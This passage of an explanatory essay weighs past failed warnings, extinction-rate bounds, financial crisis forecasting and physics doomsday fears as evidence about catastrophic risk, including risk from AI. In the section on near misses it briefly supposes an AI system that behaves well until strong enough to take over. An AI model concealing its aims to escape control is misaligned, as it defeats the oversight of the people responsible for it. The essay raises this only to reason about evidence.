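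According to *How to Select Observers* (2020), the doomsday argument requires that one be typical of all observers over the world's lifetime, even in the question one is asking, and that everything else one knows fit into a simple prior over how long the world will last. The paper finds some of the required assumptions unreasonable and concludes that the age of our world is probably not enough to show that it will end soon. Even someone who accepts the doomsday argument has to admit that survival made the dangerous hypothesis less likely, since 21% is still well below 50%.

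Failed predictions of extinction are evidence. If each preacher who named a date for the end of the world had an independent 50% chance of being right, the world would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving 20 such dates. So we know that these preachers were not reliable forecasters. But survival is only weak evidence against someone who gave extinction a 10% chance.

### Bounds on the rate of extinction

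Two groups of researchers have tried to allow for selection when estimating how often extinction could happen. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) after physicists had considered whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. They first looked for evidence that would exist whether or not Earth had survived. For example, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

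This evidence cannot rule out vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. To estimate how often it could happen, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such destruction were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets that late, so most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. They ruled out an average interval between catastrophes of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Their main result, a rate of at most about one catastrophe per billion years, comes from the second figure.

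The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that this method fails for most catastrophes. An asteroid, for example, can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so the formation date is informative only about catastrophes that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay is one such catastrophe, and it is the main case for which the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper needs the date.

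Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used a simpler method. If humans face a constant rate of extinction μ per year, the chance that they last at least t years is

$$P(T \geq t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

A high extinction rate makes a long survival very improbable. The table shows the highest rates that could not be ruled out, depending on how improbable a survival one is willing to accept.

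| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Upper limit on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 per year |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 per year |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 per year |

They then considered the objection that a species may need a long time to develop science, so its scientists would look back on a long history however high the risk of extinction was. If the ability to do science arises by chance in a single step, this changes the limits for *Homo sapiens* by less than a factor of two, no matter how slow the step is. At a high rate of extinction, only a species that developed science unusually fast would survive long enough to do any. If the typical species lasted 1,000 years, scientists would usually look back on about 1,000 years of history,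 whereas ours look back on 200,000.

The limits fail only if science almost never arises early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They also checked their limits against species whose survival has little to do with our ability to do science. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is a median of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the median human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Both figures are consistent with the limits.

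Thomas thinks neither group needed to correct for selection. Removing the correction from Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation raises the minimum average interval from 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion. Removing it from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' calculation leaves their limits unchanged. The dispute over whether to correct for selection therefore has little effect on the conclusion that extinction from natural causes is rare. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance of such an extinction in a century would be about 0.1%.

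Neither result is reassuring about AI. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology, and the limits from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. People spent nearly all of those 200,000 years without nuclear weapons or computers. To illustrate, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. One in 1,000 is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how easily a man-made risk could exceed the natural ones.

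### Predictions that leave witnesses

The blogger's objection does not apply to most of the sceptics' record. When a catastrophe is certain to leave survivors, Q is 1 and the formula for the shadow gives P, so no correction is needed. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions would have survived to say that Ehrlich was right. There would also have been witnesses if computer failures had shut down basic services in 2000 or Germany's forests had died in the 1980s. Even a war that killed half of humanity today would leave about four billion people to record it.

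People who worry about AI therefore cannot dismiss these failed predictions by citing anthropic selection. They can still argue that famine and war are poor comparisons for AI, but that is the reference class problem again. The anthropic objection applies only to predictions that everyone would die, such as Hubinger's, and even then past survival is still some evidence.

### Near misses and smaller disasters

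Another way around the problem is to look at disasters that leave survivors. Suppose a hazard kills everyone once a century on average, and causes ten survivable disasters for every fatal one. If the events are independent, people who have come through a century should expect to have seen about ten of the smaller disasters. The chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000, so a century with none is strong evidence against such a high rate. Even someone who thinks survival itself tells us nothing about the risk can accept this argument.

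Ćirković and colleagues suggest reducing the bias in Earth's record of asteroid impacts by extrapolating from smaller impacts and comparing the result with craters elsewhere in the solar system. The Moon preserves its craters much better than Earth, but scientists cannot yet date enough of them, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about four billion years ago.

The Toba eruption may have been a near miss. Ćirković and colleagues write that it conceivably reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, which would suggest that we were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt this, because communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most of the great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. An eruption severe enough that humans would usually die out would probably have hurt their closest relatives too. A commenter on the blogger's post also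 thought the shadow was a weak argument about asteroids and supervolcanoes, because scientists know of few if any near misses with total extinction.

Near misses can also make survival less reassuring. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended peacefully, but it is evidence that nuclear war was a serious possibility. People can use that evidence without deciding how to reason about their own existence.

This method works only for hazards that have smaller versions, and it requires some idea of how often these occur compared with the fatal kind. Vacuum decay has no smaller version, so the method can't be applied to it. For AI, the smaller versions would be accidents in which a system escapes control and does limited damage. If a system could behave well until it was strong enough to take over, there might be few such accidents, so their absence would be less reassuring.

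### Which old warnings people remember

Nobody in this dispute denies that the record of warnings is also subject to ordinary survivorship bias. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who picks ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence for the diet, because he chose only people who had reached 100. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would have been good evidence.

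A similar selection effect determines which old warnings we remember. People still read Lucy Deane's report on asbestos, but it would probably be forgotten if the dust had not gone on to kill so many. Ehrlich's failed forecasts are remembered because he was famous and his critics kept repeating them. Many minor false alarms have been forgotten, and some correct warnings have become safety rules that people follow without knowing who first asked for them.

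Such filters can bias the record in either direction. In the invented history of 1,000 technologies, people gave 18 true warnings and 98 false ones, a precision of 16%. If people remember 15 of the true warnings because disasters followed, but only 10 of the false ones, precision appears to be 60%. If they instead remember only 4 of the true warnings, while critics keep citing 49 of the false ones, it appears to be about 8%.

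A researcher can avoid this bias by listing warnings before anyone knows how they turned out. Mazur came close to doing this in his study of health warnings. Someone could still make such a list for AI, since most warnings about it are recent and unresolved.

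## What financial crisis warnings show about repeated alarms

Finance comes closer than most fields to having such lists. Recessions and banking crises recur in many countries, and economists publish dated forecasts, so researchers can count both false alarms and crises that nobody predicted.

### Predicting a crisis every year

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and found that a financial crisis began in about 4% of years. It defines a crisis as severe trouble in the banking system, such as a panic in which lenders rush to withdraw their money.

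Suppose an economist in one of these countries predicts every year that a crisis will occur in the coming year. The economist's recall is 100%, because a warning comes before every crisis, but the precision is 4%. The warning comes whether or not a crisis follows, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and anyone who hears it should still put the chance of a crisis at 4%.

The economist will still look prescient eventually. If the risk is an independent 4% each year, the chance of at least one crisis is 34% within ten years and 64% within 25. About 12% of the years in the sample had a crisis within the next three, so always making the vaguer prediction of a crisis "within three years" triples the precision but still provides no information.

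An economist who never predicts a crisis is right in 96% of years. This forecast also has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the economist makes it whether or not a crisis is coming.

### The recessions that economists missed

Most professional forecasters are closer to the economist who never predicts a crisis. In 2001 Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared the growth of 63 countries with the predictions in Consensus Forecasts, a publication that averages the views of economists at banks and other firms. Loungani and Trehan (2002) report in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* that the sample had 72 recessions, meaning years in which a country's output fell. For 70 of them, the average forecast in April of the year before was for growth. The two exceptions were Russia and Ukraine in 1996. On his blog, The Unassuming Economist (2012), Loungani later wrote that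 forecasters had predicted 2 of 60 recessions in the 1990s. He added that by April 2008 they had predicted none of the nine recessions that began that year.

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) extended the study to 2014 and also counted false alarms. The 63 countries it covered had 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years (one country in one year), a base rate of about 12%.

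| When economists made the forecast | Recessions predicted, of 153 | False alarms in 1,153 other years | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

The early forecasts of recession were rare but informative. Those made in April of the year before had a likelihood ratio of about 4.7, raising the probability of a recession from 12% to 38%. Forecasts of growth gave almost no reassurance, because a recession followed 148 of 1,293 of them (11.4%), while recessions occurred in 11.7% of all years. If experts in another field are equally reluctant to predict disasters, their silence should provide little comfort.

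This count may make economists look more ignorant than they were. Suppose an economist sees a one in four chance that output will fall by 3% and otherwise expects it to grow by 3%. The average of these outcomes is growth of 1.5%. If the economist published that figure and a recession came, the forecast would count as a miss. In the middle of the year before a recession, forecasters were already starting to lower their forecasts, though by far too little. Loungani advises readers to pay more attention to the risks that forecasters describe than to the central forecast.

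Economists may also have reasons not to predict a recession. Gary Shilling, a private forecaster, told a magazine that most economists are paid to be cheerleaders and that "whistle-blowers are unemployable". Other researchers found that individual forecasters follow the previous month's consensus, which protects them from being wrong alone. But the IMF's staff do not have to please investors, and their forecasts are almost the same as private ones. Forecasters also fail to predict booms, which clients would presumably like to hear about. An and colleagues therefore lean towards the explanation that forecasters lack information, but they leave the question open.

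Economists at banks may be penalised more for a false alarm than for missing a recession that everyone else missed too. Sceptics about AI risk often say that people who predict doom face no penalty for being wrong, but one has to know what experts' own profession rewards before assuming that they warn too often.

### Rajan and Roubini before 2008

Some economists warned of trouble before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the IMF, presented a paper in August 2005 at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that financial firms rewarded managers for taking risks that usually paid off but could occasionally cause enormous losses. He also warned that in a crisis, banks might stop trusting each other and refuse to lend to one another. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "largely misguided".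 Three years later, banks stopped lending to each other, much as Rajan had described.

Rajan had explained how a crisis could happen without saying when, and his later warnings are hard to score for the same reason. In 2014, as governor of India's central bank, he said very low interest rates were increasing the chance of another crash. No comparable crash followed in the next few years, but he had not given a date.

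Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, wrote in 2005 that American house prices would probably fall by at least 30% in real terms over the next three years. In 2006 he wrote that the housing slump was enough to cause a recession. The recession began in December 2007. Real house prices fell by more than a third, but this took about six years.

Roubini had also expected foreigners to become less willing to lend to America, causing the dollar to fall sharply. Many economists shared this fear, and Prospect's *How economists predicted the wrong financial crisis* (2018) calls it only half true that the profession saw nothing coming. The dollar instead rose in autumn 2008, as investors everywhere tried to get hold of it.

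His later record includes several failures. In spring 2009 he dismissed a rise in share prices as temporary, but it began a boom that lasted more than a decade. In 2012 he warned that a "perfect storm" could hit the world economy in 2013. In 2022 he predicted a long and ugly recession in the United States, which did not come. These are only some of his forecasts, so his precision cannot be calculated from them. But they are a reason not to treat his success in 2006 as proof that he can generally foresee crises.

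### Bezemer's twelve successful forecasters

After the crisis, many officials said that nobody had seen it coming. The economist Dirk Bezemer thought this was wrong and searched for people who had. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, included only those who met four conditions:

- They explained how they had reached their conclusion.
- They predicted a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explained how one would lead to the other.
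- They had made the prediction themselves, in public.
- They gave some indication of timing.

Twelve people qualified, including Roubini, Robert Shiller of Yale and the British writer Fred Harrison. Harrison had said in 2005 that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008. Bezemer left out Rajan because he had not said when trouble might come. But he included Kurt Richebächer, an investment newsletter writer who had predicted in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future".

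Bezemer knew that some of his twelve could have been lucky. He warned of a "stopped clock syndrome", in which people forget the failed predictions and repeat the successful ones. If 300 commentators each had a 4% chance of publishing a suitable warning regardless of the evidence, we would expect twelve to do so. He argued that lucky guessers would have little theory in common, whereas his twelve all worried about growing debt and how credit flows between lenders, households and firms.

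This answer is weaker than it seems. Bezemer required an explanation of how falling property prices would cause a recession, and it is hard to give one without mentioning debt. More importantly, he did not count the people who reasoned in the same way and were wrong. If economists who worry about debt predict a recession in most years, it means little that some of them predicted one in 2006. Clarke and Eddy's study of Cassandras also leaves out the people who reasoned in the same way as its successful forecasters and were wrong.

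Inclusion on Bezemer's list does not guarantee that a forecast was correct. Steve Keen, an Australian economist, wrote in 2006 that the economy would be in recession long before the growth of debt reversed. Bezemer lists him under Australia, where annual output did not fall in 2008, 2009 or any other year that An and colleagues studied. By 2010 Keen had also lost a bet that house prices there would fall steeply. A list compiled from successes can still become a credential for the people on it. Fabius Maximus' *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession* (2014) notes that Keen cites an article by Bezemer as evidence that he foresaw the crisis.

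### When a correct forecast is a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a mathematical model and tested it in two laboratory experiments and on forecasts by professional economists.

Their reasoning is that extreme events are rare, and the evidence as a whole seldom points strongly to one. A careful forecaster who weighs all the evidence will therefore seldom predict an extreme event. Someone who overreacts to a single sign predicts them much more often, so they are more likely to be among the few who are right when one happens.

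To see how strong this effect can be, suppose crises come in 4% of years and there are 100 careful forecasters and 100 reckless ones.

| | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning before a crisis | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of a warning in a quiet year | 0.5% | 40% |
| People who correctly predict a given crisis | 10 | 50 |
| Precision of their warnings | 45% | 5% |
| Share of all years they get right | 96% | 60% |

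Five in six of the people who correctly predict a financial crisis are reckless forecasters, and their next warning is almost no evidence that another crisis is coming. Careful forecasters are 20 times as likely to warn of a crisis when one is coming as when one isn't, but the public is less likely to have heard of a careful forecaster who predicted the last crisis.

Denrell and Fang tested real forecasters using three years of predictions of interest rates, inflation and similar figures from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. They called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who correctly predicted more of these outcomes were less accurate overall, and the one who got the most of them right was the least accurate of all. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell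 thinks the same is true of entrepreneurs who become famous for one big success.

A reviewer on the investment blog Daily Speculations objected that the forecasts covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of accuracy was unusual. The period also contains no financial crisis. Forecasting an interest rate 20% away from the average forecast is very different from predicting a banking collapse, so the result applies to people like Roubini only by analogy.

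Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether someone's warnings are useful. In the invented example, a person who never warned would be right in 96% of years, slightly more often than the careful forecasters. For rare disasters, the likelihood ratio of someone's warnings is a better measure.

### Warnings based on credit and prices

Greenwood and colleagues provide the figures needed to calculate this ratio for a rule instead of a person. Economists have long suspected that crises follow booms in which people borrow heavily to buy assets whose prices are rising. Lenders become too optimistic as prices rise, and borrowers cannot repay when prices fall.

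The rule signals danger in businesses when their debt has grown unusually fast relative to the economy over three years (in the top fifth of the sample) and share prices have also risen fast (in the top third). The rule for households uses household debt and house prices. The chance of a crisis within three years was about 7% when neither debt nor prices had grown fast, compared with 45% after a signal from businesses and 37% after one from households. Fast growth in debt alone was a much weaker predictor.

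The table compares several versions of the rule. Each likelihood ratio is the share of crises that had a signal in the three years before, divided by the same share for years in which no crisis began.

| Signal | Signal years with a crisis in the next three years | Crises with a signal in the three years before | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and households together | 15 of 19 (79%) | 7 of 44 (16%) | 5.5 |
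| Businesses | 34 of 75 (45%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 3.7 |
| Households | 42 of 114 (37%) | 21 of 44 (48%) | 3.1 |
| Either | 61 of 170 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 3.0 |
| Either, with looser thresholds | 103 of 515 (20%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 1.4 |
| A warning every year | 12% | 100% | 1 |

The looser rule catches more crises but gives many more false alarms. At the extreme, such a rule would be like an economist who warns of a crisis every year. Even the signal from businesses was wrong in 41 of 75 cases. A critic could list these failures, but a government that ignored the signal would be ignoring a risk of crisis several times higher than normal.

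Researchers who already know when crises happened can choose a rule that fits them. When Greenwood and colleagues set the thresholds using only earlier data, the increase in risk was 34 percentage points instead of 38 for businesses, and 24 instead of 30 for households. Ending the analysis in 2000 did not weaken the original rule, so the result does not depend on the 2008 crisis. Counting signals still overstates the evidence, because one boom can produce a signal for several years in a row and booms often happen in many countries at once.

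Whether to act on a signal depends on the price of each mistake. Let p be the probability of a crisis, M the loss from failing to act when the danger is real, and F the loss from acting unnecessarily. In a simple version of Greenwood and colleagues' model, acting is worthwhile if

$$pM > (1-p)F$$

If the chance of a crisis is 40%, acting on a warning is worthwhile when a missed crisis (M) does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (F). If the chance is 7%, M has to be about 13 times F. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that governments should do nothing only if they think false alarms are extremely harmful compared with missed crises. They also found that economies grew at about their normal rate after false alarms. This suggests that the booms did little harm when no crisis followed, but it doesn't show what governments would have lost by restraining them.

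### Whether the warning changes with conditions

Unlike the economist who warns every year, Greenwood and colleagues' rule sometimes gives no warning. When judging someone's warning, it therefore helps to know what they said in calmer times and what would make them withdraw it. The same information helps in judging people who offer reassurance.

Repeating a warning is not a fault in itself. The household rule signalled danger in the United States every year from 2002 to 2006, and the crisis came in 2007. If a crisis must follow within three years for a signal to count as correct, the 2002 and 2003 signals were false alarms. In 2005, an economist who gave the same warnings and would withdraw them after the crash would have seemed much like a habitual pessimist. Telling them apart would have required checking what each had said in the 1990s, or about countries where debt was growing slowly.

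A person who constantly warns of crises may still find good evidence of one. If a habitual pessimist shows that house prices have doubled relative to rents, people have reason to worry, even though the pessimism alone is not evidence.

This test is harder to apply to AI. Debt and asset prices rise and fall, so a financial forecaster has many chances to relax. AI capabilities have only increased since the warnings became prominent, so a person whose concern follows those capabilities would to date have given much the same warnings as a person who simply becomes more alarmed every year.

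Greenwood and colleagues could also set their thresholds because they had 50 crises to learn from. Nobody has seen a catastrophe caused by AI, so nobody can measure what share of them a given warning sign would catch, or how often the sign would appear without one. There is also no stable base rate like the 4% for financial crises, since the danger from AI may change with each new generation of systems. Checking whether a person lowers their estimate when a safety test goes well would show whether they respond to evidence, but not whether 10% is correct.

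## Fears that a physics experiment would end the world

Physicists have also had to judge possible catastrophes without any past cases to count. Since the 1940s, people have feared that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere or that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. These fears are closer to the claim about AI than forecasts of famine or recession are, because each concerned something people were building that others thought might kill everyone.

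### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a few physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Atomic nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse, which releases energy. If the bomb heated nitrogen until its nuclei fused, the extra heat might make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

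Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Compton later recalled that they decided more experiments were needed. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, a leading expert on fusion, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. He had not believed in it "from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller soon agreed with him.

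The first atomic bomb, tested in July 1945 under the name Trinity, did not ignite the air. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in detail 13 months later, in a classified report known as LA-602. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy that the hot air would lose. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Konopinski and his co-authors called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

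$$S = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy production}}$$

The reaction can keep itself going only if the safety factor, S, is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and that each fusion would release as much energy as any likely reaction could. Even then, S never fell below about 1.6, and it was that low only at around 100 billion degrees. A nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees.

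The bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume. The fast particles from each fusion would travel about 57 metres through air, so many of them would escape a smaller fireball without heating it. Heating a sphere of that radius to the most dangerous temperature would take all the energy from more than a million kilograms of nuclear fuel, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

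Konopinski and his co-authors still allowed for a "distant" possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They also warned that a reaction might do worldwide damage through radioactive contamination even if it died out within a few hundred metres. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion reactions. For security reasons, the young scientists who used it were not told directly why anyone wanted the results. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed.

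People had similar worries about the hydrogen in the oceans, especially before the underwater tests of 1946. Bethe pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the main hydrogen reaction is so slow that a star at 20 million degrees would take billions of years to use up its fuel. That is too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10<sup>17</sup>. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the sea would take 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains, and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

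### Compton's three in a million

People sometimes say that the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, he would have stopped the work if the chance had been greater than three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower.

In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley cited Buck's figure in a warning about nuclear tests. Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He also said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe suggested another explanation, that Compton kept worrying because he had never seen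 the calculations. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, about one-ninth of the figure Buck reported.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure of three in a million, since LA-602 doesn't estimate the probability. But Compton never corrected the article, so Kent infers that he probably did give the figure, and that he regarded a real risk of that size as just about acceptable in wartime. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so that risk equated to about 7,000 expected deaths. The figure may show how much risk Compton would accept, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the test was.

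### The Castle Bravo test

In 1954 designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had produced LA-602, made a serious mistake about another nuclear reaction. On 1 March the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in the Castle Bravo test. The designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7, which produced more fuel for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

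In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use this case to show that expert physicists can overlook something important even when they know the stakes are high. The yield was about two and a half times the middle of the predicted range. If Konopinski and his co-authors had underestimated energy production by the same factor, their lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to below 1.

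However, that safety factor applied only at temperatures that no bomb could produce, and it already assumed that nitrogen would fuse as readily as possible. Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so they had no reason to overestimate the reactions. A calculation that overstates the danger at every uncertain step can still reach the right conclusion despite an error of this size, but it may be wrong if it omits a different kind of process.

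### Colliders and cosmic rays

A particle collider smashes particles together at close to the speed of light. People became worried about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, shortly before it opened in 2000. People had similar fears about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European physics laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008.

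Critics of the colliders feared that a collision might set off vacuum decay, in which empty space drops into a state of lower energy. They also feared strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei, convert them into strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

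The remaining fear was of microscopic black holes. Theory predicts that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost immediately by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this. In 2001 two physicists suggested that if a collider produced black holes, researchers could use it to test the theory. Critics then asked why anyone judging the collider's safety should assume that the theory was right.

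Physicists answered these fears with the cosmic-ray argument, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees had first used against vacuum decay in 1983. Cosmic rays are particles from space that constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a world, the Moon would probably not have lasted 4.5 billion years.

This argument has a gap for strangelets and black holes. A cosmic ray hits matter that is almost at rest, so anything dangerous it created would keep moving very fast and might pass straight through the Moon. Collider beams meet head-on, so their products can be much slower and might stay inside the Earth.

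In 1999 Arnon Dar and his colleagues tried to estimate the risk from strangelets by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would then destroy the stars, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. From this, Dar's team calculated that the chance of disaster was less than 2 in a billion for each year RHIC ran.

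Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with black holes in 2008. As Ord and colleagues explain, they gave three arguments, each of which would still apply if the one before it failed:

- Several different physical theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate quickly.
- If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have slowed down and stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth is still here.
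- If they were both stable and uncharged, they could pass through the Earth at high speed, but not through a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. A black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed these stars, and astronomers can see many that are very old.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. Their argument about old, dense stars filled a gap in the earlier reasoning because it did not depend on how fast the black holes were moving. In the cases those stars could not rule out, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last.

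### Kent's criticism of the early reviews

The reviews of RHIC had been less careful. Like Dar's group, a panel led by Wit Busza used the survival of the Moon to calculate upper limits on the risk. Kent multiplied such limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to find how many expected deaths each limit would allow.

| Upper limit for ten years of RHIC | Probability | Expected deaths at the limit |
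|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar's group, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar's group, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza's group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent did not find Dar's main limit reassuring on its own. It allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and he thought the government would never have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill that many people. British rules on nuclear waste did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the whole world would require a limit of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. Kent got an even stricter limit, 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>, when he also counted the people who might live over the next billion years.

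These are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. Kent accepted that it was zero if current theory was right, but he objected to the claim that the limits alone proved the experiment safe. Multiplying such a limit by the world's population is the standard way to compare a small chance of a huge loss with a larger chance of a small one, though the leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd".

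Some of the reviewers' statements were wrong. Dar and his colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their upper limit on the risk was 2 in a billion per year, which over 500 million years allows the destruction of the Earth to be close to certain. Busza's group at first described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they withdrew their reassurances about the limits and said the theoretical arguments were enough on their own.

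As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek fresh authorisation or publicise the change, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version. He also objected that the laboratories had chosen the reviewers themselves. Like other builders, particle physicists have an interest in seeing their projects go ahead, and they are not experts in deciding how much risk the public should bear. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable limit long before an experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it. Finding such experts is difficult because few people outside particle physics can check a calculation about strangelets. But Kent's criticism shows that someone outside the project can find mistakes in how reviewers interpret their numbers without redoing the physics.

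### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A calculated probability also depends on the argument behind it. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety review gives only the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Call this chance r, let f be the chance that the argument is flawed, and let d be the chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability of catastrophe is

$$r\,(1 - f) + f\,d$$

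Suppose a review puts r at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is then

$$(10^{-9} \times 0.999) + (10^{-3} \times 10^{-3}) \approx 10^{-6}$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the review. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. This is why an extremely small figure for r adds little. Mangano once spoke of a chance below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> that black holes at the LHC would cause a disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even if both of the 1 in 1,000 figures above were one in a billion instead, the total would be 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>, and Mangano's figure would make no difference to it.

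A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One study estimated that if every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted. The calculation by Dar's group had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 3 in 1,000 chance that the argument was flawed. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored anthropic selection.

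It is much harder to say how likely a catastrophe would be if the safety argument were wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that people would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the LHC and that its safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could assume such a low figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word.

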